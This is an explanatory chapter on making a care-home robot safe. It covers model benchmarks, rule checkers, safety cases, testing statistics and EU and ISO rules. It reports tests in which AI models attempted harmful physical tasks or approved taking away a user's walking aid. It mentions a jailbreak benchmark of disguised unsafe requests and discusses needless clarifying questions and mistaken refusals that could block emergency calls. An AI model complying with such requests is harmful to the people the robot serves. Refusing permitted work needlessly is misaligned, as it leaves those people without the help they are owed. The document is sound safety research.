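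The image test measured whether models respect the limits of a particular robot's body. A prompt might state that each arm can lift 10 kilograms and ask the model to point to everything the robot may pick up. A single point on a forbidden object counted as a violation. Models made the most mistakes about the shape and type of the gripper, perhaps because their training data contained little about robot hardware. Every image in the test contained at least one forbidden object, so the violation rates are higher than they would be in ordinary scenes. Even so, designers shouldn't rely on a model to judge weight from an image when the robot has a force sensor in its wrist, because the robot can lift an object a centimetre, weigh it and put it back if it's too heavy.

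The small, fast models that a robot could run continuously on board generally did worse. GPT-5 mini was 20 per cent less accurate than GPT-5 at recognising injuries in text, but the even smaller GPT-5 nano was only 5 per cent less accurate, so size alone does not explain the differences. Giving models more time to reason improved their compliance with physical limits, and models given additional training on worked examples of safety reasoning did better than all the others on this test. However, longer reasoning reduces the speed advantage of small models.

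Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, read too much into these results. They describe a care-home resident who asks a robot for her insulin, and cite violation rates above 30 per cent as proof that models fail to recognise when to refuse. Those rates come from tests in which models pointed at objects in pictures, which is a different skill from knowing who may give out medicine. Eide and Holt, whose company proposes its own certification scheme, are right that a test of the model leaves out faulty sensors, imprecise motors and errors that build up over a long shift.

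### The Gemini Robotics models

In DeepMind's robots, an embodied reasoning (ER) model plans the task and calls lower-level controllers, often a VLA model, to carry out each step. When DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 in April 2026, it said the model was 10 per cent better at detecting injury risks in videos, according to Blockchain News' *Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Safety Breakthrough*. This relative gain does not show how often the model was still wrong.

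The next release suggests it was often wrong. DeepMind launched Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, with ER 2 as its planner. In *Gemini Robotics 2*, an article on a software vendor's site, Utomo (2026) copied these percentages from DeepMind's chart.

| Test | ER 1.6 | ER 2 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following safety instructions | 47.2 | 97.9 | 95.9 | 91.4 |
| Human proximity (1 metre) | 51.1 | 93.0 | 77.1 | 83.4 |

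If the copy is accurate, a model DeepMind built for robots followed safety instructions less reliably in April than two general-purpose models did in July. ER 2 then overtook both, even though DeepMind built it on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a fast model. ER 2's score is far better than any in ASIMOV-2.0, but the size of the improvement is uncertain unless both tests used the same kind of questions.

Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear. This is useful, but it can't replace the proved stop. At top speed, the care-flat robot's base needs to be at least 1.21 metres from a walking person, so a model that reliably noticed people within one metre would notice them too late. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as "not a guaranteed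 safety-rated system" and treats the company's safeguards as layers, none of which is perfect. The terms of use are stricter, and the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), rules out safety-critical uses such as healthcare. Handing hot drinks to a frail woman is close to such a use and may count as one.

With ER 2, DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests the planner's decisions about its tools. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that it measures whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls, correctly predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a human for help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu also list monitoring the surroundings. In the care flat, the planner should refuse to call the handover controller while the child is holding out her hand for the tea. It should recognise that the arm cannot reach the top shelf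 before it tries, and if two identical bottles stand by the sink, it should ask which one the resident means.

This is a better design than asking whether a picture looks dangerous, because it tests the decision the robot has to make. DeepMind's launch announcements give no scores for it, and Utomo notes that the results are in a separate safety technical report. Anyone using such scores should check for unnecessary questions as well as missed ones, since a model that asks every time could get full marks for asking when uncertain. Suppose the resident makes 40 requests a day and two are unclear. A model that asks about both, and about a tenth of the others, interrupts someone about six times a day, about four of them unnecessarily. People who get needless questions every day may start to answer without thinking.

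DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), the company also published ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of several hundred disguised unsafe requests. Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises the new robot's decisions, resisted 99.5 per cent of them. ER 2 had resisted only 82 per cent, although it scored 97.9 per cent for following safety instructions.

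The new system also checks its reasoning for dangers while the robot acts. DeepMind reports that this increased safe task completion by 33 per cent near obstacles and 43 per cent near people. If the 43 per cent is a relative increase, the completion rate near people could have risen from 40 to 57 per cent or from 65 to 93 per cent, and only 93 per cent would begin to be safe enough for a home. Infobae notes that nobody outside the company has verified the results.

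### Tests from outside the developer

DeepMind wrote the ASIMOV tests, generated much of their content with its own models, and used the tests to promote its products. The results may still be accurate, and others can repeat the tests because the benchmarks are public. But tests by people with no stake in the models have shown much worse performance.

Robocurve, a company that builds robot benchmarks, published RoboHarm in September 2026. It connected Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and MolmoAct2, a smaller robot-control model, to a pair of real arms and asked them to do five things a safe robot should refuse. These included stabbing a baby doll, putting a screwdriver in a toaster and pouring containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup. Each model got each request 20 times. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that Fable refused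 the doll task every time and attempted everything else. Astra refused twice in 100 trials and completed the task in 60. MolmoAct2, which cannot refuse in words, never refused. It completed the task in only six trials because it was not very capable.

The doll request was the only one that named a violent act or had a human-like target, so Fable may have been reacting to either. The other four tasks are more worrying in a home. For example, a confused resident could innocently ask for the two cleaning products in one bucket without using any violent language.

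These results seem to conflict with DeepMind's chart, where other recent models from the same two companies followed more than 90 per cent of safety instructions. This is probably because the tests measure different things. In DeepMind's test, the model has to obey a stated limit, while in RoboHarm it has to notice an unstated danger and let that override a direct request. Robocurve also simply asked the models to do the tasks, so its results are weak evidence of how a model with a good constitution would behave. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* adds that the test used only five scenes and one wording for each request. The test did not include a Gemini model.

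An academic study from November 2025 is closer to the care flat. Lindahl (2025) reports that the models in the study overwhelmingly approved a command to take a wheelchair, crutch or cane away from its user. A robot could carry off the resident's walking frame without exceeding any speed or force limit, and she might fall ten minutes later on her way to the bathroom. Andrew Hundt, a co-author of the study, says every model failed. The models were older, and some may do better now, but the researchers' advice does not depend on the exact failure rate. They argue that a language model should not be the only system controlling a robot in caregiving or home assistance, as reported in King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*.

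### Models compared with explicit rules

Foundation models cover more situations than rules do, but unevenly. A SLEEC rule covers a pill in a child's mouth only if someone thought of pills when writing it. A robot using a foundation model might recognise that danger without a rule, but still mix bleach with ammonia. A rule against pouring two cleaning products into the same container would prevent this, provided the robot could read the labels.

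Rules are also more consistent. The program that enforced SLEEC rules in the rehabilitation centre would respond tomorrow as it did in its tests. In RoboHarm, Astra got the same request 20 times, to put a compressed-air can on a burner, and it refused once and attempted the task 19 times. A family can work around a robot that always refuses a request, or complain about one that never does, but it's much harder to plan around one that refuses occasionally.

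Rules are also faster. That program took less than a tenth of a second on average, and the filters on motor commands can be faster still. Fable's refusals took a median of 23 seconds, though much of this delay may come from how Robocurve connected the model. ER 2 is built for quicker responses, but Utomo notes that its streaming service accepts only one image per second. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 locates key moments in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. At 50 millilitres a second, an error that size could spill a quarter of a small cup. A model is fast enough to decide whether to start making tea, but a level sensor or a measured dose should determine when to stop pouring.

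No one can yet prove what a foundation model will do. Designers can check an explicit agent against every combination of its beliefs, but they can only sample a foundation model's answers. Benchmarks are small samples; ASIMOV-2.0, for example, has 770 items. If a model got them all right, its error rate on similar cases could still be as high as about 1 in 260, at 95 per cent confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, designers would need about 30,000 tests without a failure, drawn from the situations the robot will meet.

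It makes sense to let the model add prohibitions but never remove them. If the robot may act only when the rules, the filters and the model all allow it, a mistaken approval by the model cannot invalidate a proof that the robot never does a particular thing. But a mistaken refusal could still do harm by stopping the robot from calling for help after a fall, so emergency calls should bypass the model.

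### Letting a model write the constraint and a checker enforce it

Hybrid systems combine a foundation model with formal logic. RoboGuard, from 2025, uses a language model's knowledge of what things are to turn general safety rules into temporal-logic constraints for the scene in front of the robot. A separate program then makes the robot's plan comply exactly with those constraints.

Suppose the general rule is "keep hot drinks out of children's reach". The robot's list of the scene includes a steaming mug, a child on the carpet, a low sofa table and a high shelf. The model works out that the child can reach the sofa table but not the shelf, and writes

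$$G\,\neg\,\text{on}(\text{mug}, \text{sofaTable}).$$

The resident asks for her tea on the sofa table, and the planner proposes to pick up the mug, drive to the sofa and put the mug down. The checker goes through these steps in order, recording what is true after each one. The formula is false after the third step, when the mug is on the table, so the checker rejects the plan before the robot moves. The planner can then try the shelf, or ask the resident whether to wait until the child has gone.

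Other systems apply checks at different stages. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, describes Safety Chip, which checks a language model's proposed actions against temporal rules, blocks violations and prompts the model to try again. RoboSafe generates checks that consider recent actions as well as the proposed one, which matters for dangers that build up over several steps, such as turning on the hob and then leaving the kitchen. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) covers SAFE-SMART, which translates written safety requirements into a temporal logic for measured signals and applies them to recorded runs. Because it checks runs afterwards, it can show designers that a robot broke a rule but cannot prevent that violation.

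A hybrid guarantees that no plan that passes will break the formula, provided that the checker is correct and each step has its expected effect. But a foundation model has written the formula, and nothing proves that the formula captures the rule. If the model overlooks the child, it writes no constraint and the checker approves the plan. If it writes a constraint about "mug 2" when the robot is holding "mug 1", the plan satisfies the formula without being any safer. The formula can also go out of date, for instance when the child climbs onto a chair and can reach the shelf.

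Designers can catch some of these errors automatically. A program can reject formulas that name objects missing from the scene, and a solver can check for conflicts between constraints, as it does for SLEEC rules. The robot can also request new constraints whenever someone enters the room or an object moves, and keep holding the mug until the new constraints arrive. None of these checks would find a child the camera did not detect.

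How much protection the hybrid adds depends on whether its two models fail together. Suppose the planner proposes an unsafe plan in 10 per cent of risky situations, and the model that writes the constraints misses the relevant one in 5 per cent. If these failures are independent, an unsafe plan gets through in

$$0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.5 \text{ per cent}$$

of risky situations. If every missed constraint coincides with an unsafe plan, the figure is 5 per cent, ten times higher. Failures are likely to coincide if one model does both jobs from the same camera image, because a model that doesn't notice the child will neither plan around her nor write a rule about her. The designers should therefore use different models and, where they can, different sensors, then measure how often both fail on the same scene.

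They can also use a foundation model before the robot enters the flat, when there is no hurry. Someone has to describe an unwanted behaviour before the solver can look for gaps in the SLEEC rules, and people tend to describe accidents they have already imagined. Sermanet and colleagues' method of making ordinary pictures more dangerous could supply hundreds of others, based on photographs of the resident's rooms. The solver would check which of these the rules allow, and the family and the designers would decide which gaps need a new rule. A reviewer can dismiss a foolish suggestion in a minute, and the robot can apply the explicit rules that come from good ones in milliseconds.

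## Building the case for deployment

The explicit rules, the speed proofs and the benchmark scores each support a different claim about the care-flat robot. Before the designers leave it alone with the resident and a cup of hot tea, someone has to decide whether those claims together show that it is safe enough. A safety case sets out the reasoning as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with one claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until a proof, a test or a record can support each one.

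Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has symbols for claims, evidence, assumptions and the reasoning that connects them. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater inspection robot whose developers used this notation. They also describe a factory robot that must hand table legs to a person only when the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure are all correct. The researchers checked this requirement with several methods, including formal verification and simulation-based testing, so that each could corroborate the others.

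### A safety case for a cup of tea

Suppose the top claim is that the robot seriously injures someone in fewer than one in ten million hot-drink handovers. If 100,000 such robots each served six drinks a day, that would allow about 22 serious injuries a year. Engineers can't determine whether that is acceptable, so regulators and families should have a say in the limit.

The stated use also needs limits: the resident is sitting in her armchair, the robot's base stays still during the handover, and the cup has a lid. The designers have added a temperature sensor to the gripper.

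| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumptions | Who monitors it after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moving base never drives into anyone on the way | Proofs of the speed filter and stopping distance, brake tests on the flat's floors | The scanner detects legs, the tyres grip, nobody walks faster than 1.6 m/s | The robot compares each stop with the predicted distance, and the manufacturer reviews the results monthly |
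| Near her hand, the gripper moves at no more than 0.21 m/s | Calculation from the force limit, collisions with an instrumented dummy hand | The limit suits her skin and bones, her own hand moves slowly | The care worker looks for bruises |
| The gripper lets go only when she is holding the cup | Model checking of the release rule, staged handovers with people who have tremors | The wrist sensor can distinguish a pull from a tremor | The robot logs the forces, and the manufacturer looks for near misses |
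| A spill does not cause a serious burn | Measurements of temperature and of leaks from tipped cups | Someone has fitted the lid, the temperature sensor is accurate | The care worker checks the lid and the sensor |
| The robot never hands a hot drink to a child | Solver checks of the rules, recognition tests on new images | The camera sees the child and the program labels her correctly | The daughter reports mistakes, and the manufacturer adds them to the tests |
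| If the power, camera or main controller fails, the arm stops and keeps hold of the cup | Deliberate faults on the real robot | No single cause disables both the controller and its fallback | A technician repeats the tests every year |

Proofs and formal checks appear in only three rows, and each of those rows depends on an assumption that only measurement can support. The measures in the fourth row, a lid and cooler tea, involve no advanced methods but probably protect the resident most, because they help whether the spill comes from a bad grasp, a collision or a cause nobody has thought of.

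The argument also needs a claim that the list is complete, which is much harder to support. Even if all six sub-claims are well supported, the resident might take the cup correctly, fall asleep and tip the tea into her lap, and she could get burned if someone had forgotten the lid. Care workers are likely to think of such cases, and a foundation model can suggest others, but no method shows that the designers have found them all.

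Monitoring matters because the assumptions can stop being true, such as when the family buys a new rug, the tyres wear down or the resident's tremor gets worse. For each assumption, the designers should decide in advance what observation counts as a warning and what the robot must then stop doing. For example, if the base takes 10 per cent longer than predicted to stop three days in a row, the robot could be restricted to carrying cold drinks until a technician visits.

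### What testing alone can show

The designers could ignore this structure, run the robot and count the injuries. If the chance of a dangerous failure in one trial is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

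The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 handovers without a failure, the designers can say only that the failure rate is probably below 1 per cent. To support the top claim this way, they would need 30 million handovers, which would take one robot about 13,700 years at six a day.

The same reasoning applies to failures per hour. The ISO 13849-1 level that collaborative robots commonly target limits dangerous failures to one per million hours. Showing that a robot stays below that rate takes about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, which is 342 years of continuous operation for one robot or 125 days for a thousand.

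If one dangerous failure occurs, the bound rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the designers need 4.7 million hours in total. If they then repair the fault, the earlier hours count only if they can show that the repair changed nothing else. This is a serious problem for a VLA model that its developer retrains every month. A thousand robots collect about 730,000 hours in a month, so each version would be replaced before it had a quarter of the hours it needed.

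The trials also have to be independent and resemble the robot's real work. A thousand handovers to the same healthy engineer in the same laboratory provide little evidence of how the robot will perform with a resident whose hands shake, and the formula cannot correct for that.

### How proof reduces the testing

A proof rules out a failure as long as its assumptions hold, so designers can test the assumptions instead of waiting for accidents. Suppose someone steps in front of the robot's moving base about once an hour, and a proof shows that the base will stop in time if the scanner detects the person and the brakes work as specified. If the limit is one collision in a million hours, the scanner or brakes can fail in at most one in a million of these encounters.

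Checking this still takes 3 million trials, but each staged trial lasts perhaps ten seconds. The total is about 8,300 hours instead of 3 million, so ten test rigs could finish in five weeks. This shortcut is possible because the proof removes the need to also test every route, speed and command that might lead up to the encounter.

Breaking an accident into steps can save even more. Suppose a serious burn requires the cup to tip, the lid to leak and the tea to be too hot. If the cup tips in one in 1,000 handovers, the lid leaks in one in 100 tips and the tea is too hot one time in 100, the burn rate is

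$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}.$$

Supporting these three figures separately takes about 3,000 handovers, 300 tipped cups and 300 temperature readings, all without a failure. That is 3,600 trials instead of 30 million, although the confidence that all three bounds hold together is below 95 per cent.

The multiplication is valid only if the steps fail independently. A care worker in a hurry might forget the lid and also not let the tea cool. If that happens before one in 1,000 handovers, it alone raises the burn rate to one in a million, ten times the limit. Farrell and colleagues describe a mine-inspection drone whose developers carried out a dependent failure analysis to look for such shared causes. In the flat, the robot could refuse to lift a cup that has no lid or is too hot, which would remove this shared cause as long as its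 sensors worked.

A proof reduces the need for testing much less when its main assumption is that the robot recognizes something correctly. To test the assumption that "the camera detects a child's hand", the designers need a very large sample, because hands, sleeves and lighting conditions vary so much. A proof about a model also doesn't remove the need to test the program that runs on the robot, as the unverified Python code in the nuclear inspection robot showed.

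### Testing in a learned simulator

Some tests are too dangerous to stage with a real person but can be run in a learned simulator, which replaces the real scene with video generated by a neural network. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin et al., 2025) fine-tunes Google's Veo 2 video model on recordings of robots. Given images from four cameras and a series of planned arm positions, the fine-tuned model predicts what the cameras will show next. The VLA model under test uses these predicted images in place of real ones to choose its next movements, and the cycle repeats.

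The researchers compared the simulator with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots, using eight versions of a Gemini Robotics model and five tabletop tasks. The simulator ranked the versions accurately on familiar scenes, but success rates were lower in simulation than on the real robots. It also predicted which changes to a scene would most hurt the best version's performance. Extra soft toys on the table mattered least, a coloured cloth in the background mattered more, and an unfamiliar object to handle mattered most.

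To measure errors in this ranking, the researchers identified every pair of conditions that the simulator had ranked in the wrong order. For each condition, they took the largest real difference in success rate among its misordered pairs, or zero if it had none, then averaged these values over all conditions. The average was 0.06, or 6 percentage points, so the simulator mostly confused conditions of similar difficulty.

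They also used an image editor to add hazards to the scenes. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot reached for the block and touched a person's hand. The researchers then reproduced the contact on a real robot with props. This gave strong evidence of a danger without putting anyone's hand at risk. The same test with a cup instead of a block would suit the care-flat robot.

A simulation without accidents is much weaker evidence. Choromanski and colleagues report that contact with small objects is hard to simulate, and that objects sometimes appear from nowhere. People also had to score each 8-second episode, and three million hours would require 1.35 billion of them. The researchers plan to add automatic scoring, which would remove that work, but running more episodes still won't reveal that a lid can come off if the video model always shows lids staying on.

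The low success rates in the simulator do not provide a safety margin either, because a simulated robot could drop the block more often than the real one and still touch people's hands less often.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It may not cover every home robot, because it excludes household appliances for domestic use that already fall under the EU's rules on electrical or radio equipment. It does not define "household appliance". The exclusion doesn't seem to fit a robot with an arm that serves hot drinks to a frail woman, but the manufacturer should establish early whether it applies.

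If the regulation applies, several of its safety requirements bear directly on the tea.

- Nothing the machine is holding may fall, even if the power fails. A gripper that needs power to stay closed would break this rule. A spring could keep it closed, as long as the resident could still free a trapped finger.
- The manufacturer must take steps to eliminate the risk of injury from hot materials. It must also remove hazards where it can before relying on protective devices, and use protective devices before relying on warnings. A lid and cooler tea therefore come before a label that reads "caution, hot".
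- A machine must be stable enough not to fall over during any action that involves it. This is easy for the care-flat robot and hard for a humanoid.

Other provisions concern machines that work with some autonomy and whose behaviour or logic is wholly or partly "self-evolving". Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. Formal methods suit the movement limit well, because the movement space is a safe set and a barrier function can keep the robot inside it. The task limit is harder to satisfy for a humanoid that accepts almost any spoken instruction, because its manufacturer must first define its task.

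The machine must also record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems and keep the data for a year. The draft ethical black box would not meet this requirement by itself, because it could overwrite its records after 13 minutes. Storing a year's data is feasible, since a safety filter that recorded 100 bytes ten times a second would produce about 32 gigabytes. The regulation requires these records only so that a national authority can check compliance, and it does not give the resident's daughter a right to read them.

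Where relevant, such a machine must respond to people appropriately and tell its operators "what it is going to do and why". This is the closest the regulation comes to normative reasoning, but it requires only a comprehensible reason. A robot that said "I'm opening the curtains because you asked me to" would comply even if the resident were undressed.

The regulation also treats learned safety functions differently from conventional ones. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess any part that uses machine learning with self-evolving behaviour to ensure a safety function. Logic units with safety functions and devices that detect people are on a separate list, for which outside assessment is not always compulsory. The designers therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to base the emergency stop on a laser scanner and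 fixed logic.

The scope of "self-evolving" is less clear, and industry representatives cited by IBF Solutions say it has not been finally settled. The term clearly covers a network that keeps learning in the flat, but it may not cover one that the manufacturer trained once and then froze, although the frozen network's errors are just as hard to rule out.

### How the AI Act now applies

Until July 2026, AI safety components in machines were due to come under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) then moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, including those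 on logs, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents. According to Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers will not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves a gap of about two years, during which the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. The gap is real for matters such as data governance and bias, but the objection is overstated because the regulation's provisions on decision records and outside assessment will cover some learned safety functions from 20 January 2027, well before the new requirements are due. Manufacturers can also use standards written for the AI Act to show compliance in the interim, though a standard is a weaker protection than a legal duty.

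The curtain rule could still bring part of the care-flat robot directly under the AI Act, because a program that infers distress from a resident's heart rate may well count as emotion recognition. The Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use, and its obligations for those uses begin on 2 December 2027.

### Standards for robots

Standards are not laws, but Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told a conference that companies have to follow them when customers or regulators demand certification (ZDNet Korea, February 2026). She was describing work on ISO 25785-1, a planned safety standard for industrial mobile robots that fall over when they lose power. It groups two-legged, four-legged and balancing wheeled robots together because the experts could not easily agree on what counts as a humanoid. Work began in May 2025 and involves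 more than 120 experts from 17 countries, who aim to publish the standard in about May 2028. Since it covers industrial robots, a humanoid in the care flat would need another standard.

ISO 13482 is the closest fit for the care-flat robot. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots and treats wrong autonomous decisions as a hazard that manufacturers must reduce. A new edition for service robots had reached final approval but was still unpublished in September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026).

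China's industry ministry published a draft plan for humanoid robot standards in August 2026 and took comments until 23 September. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the standards would cover testing, safety, ethical requirements and social-impact assessment, with a target date of 2028.

| Instrument | Status | Does it ask for proof? | Does it ask for normative reasoning? |
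|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | No, it asks for a risk assessment and, for some learned parts, outside assessment | No, but some robots must explain their planned actions |
| AI Act requirements for machinery | Due in the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 | No | No |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Published, for industrial robots | No | No |
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition available, new edition in final approval in September 2026 | No | No, but it treats wrong decisions as a hazard |
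| ISO 25785-1 | Planned for about May 2028, for industrial robots | Not in the announced plans | Not in the announced plans |
| China's humanoid standards | Draft plan, August 2026 | Not in the announced plans | Not for the robot itself, though the plan includes ethical requirements for developing and using it |

A manufacturer could therefore meet all the current requirements without any mathematical proofs. Proofs can still serve as evidence, particularly for absolute requirements such as staying within a movement space. But proofs alone would not be enough, since the law also covers sharp edges, hot surfaces and instructions for use.

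### Two incidents with humanoids

In November 2025, the Russian humanoid AIdol walked onto a stage in Moscow, lost its balance and fell on its face. The developer blamed calibration. Nobody was hurt, but someone standing in front of the robot could have been. In a safety case, the fall would have tested the claim that the robot either stays upright or falls without hitting anyone. A manufacturer that could not yet show that the robot stays upright could still have supported this claim by keeping people farther away than the robot's height.

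The other case is a lawsuit whose facts are in dispute. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American company Figure AI, sued the company the same month. He alleges that Figure dismissed him after he warned that its humanoids were strong enough to fracture a skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a gash about 6 millimetres deep in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denies the allegations and says it dismissed him for poor performance.

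If the account of the refrigerator is accurate, the malfunction tested the claim that contact force stays within limits when the main controller fails. A controller failure would test the care-flat robot's speed limit near hands in the same way, so that limit has to be enforced outside the VLA model. Gruendel also alleges that the company weakened a safety plan it had shown to investors. A safety case can't prevent that, but if it records who monitors each claim and who may change it, an investigator can find out who removed a safeguard and what evidence they had.
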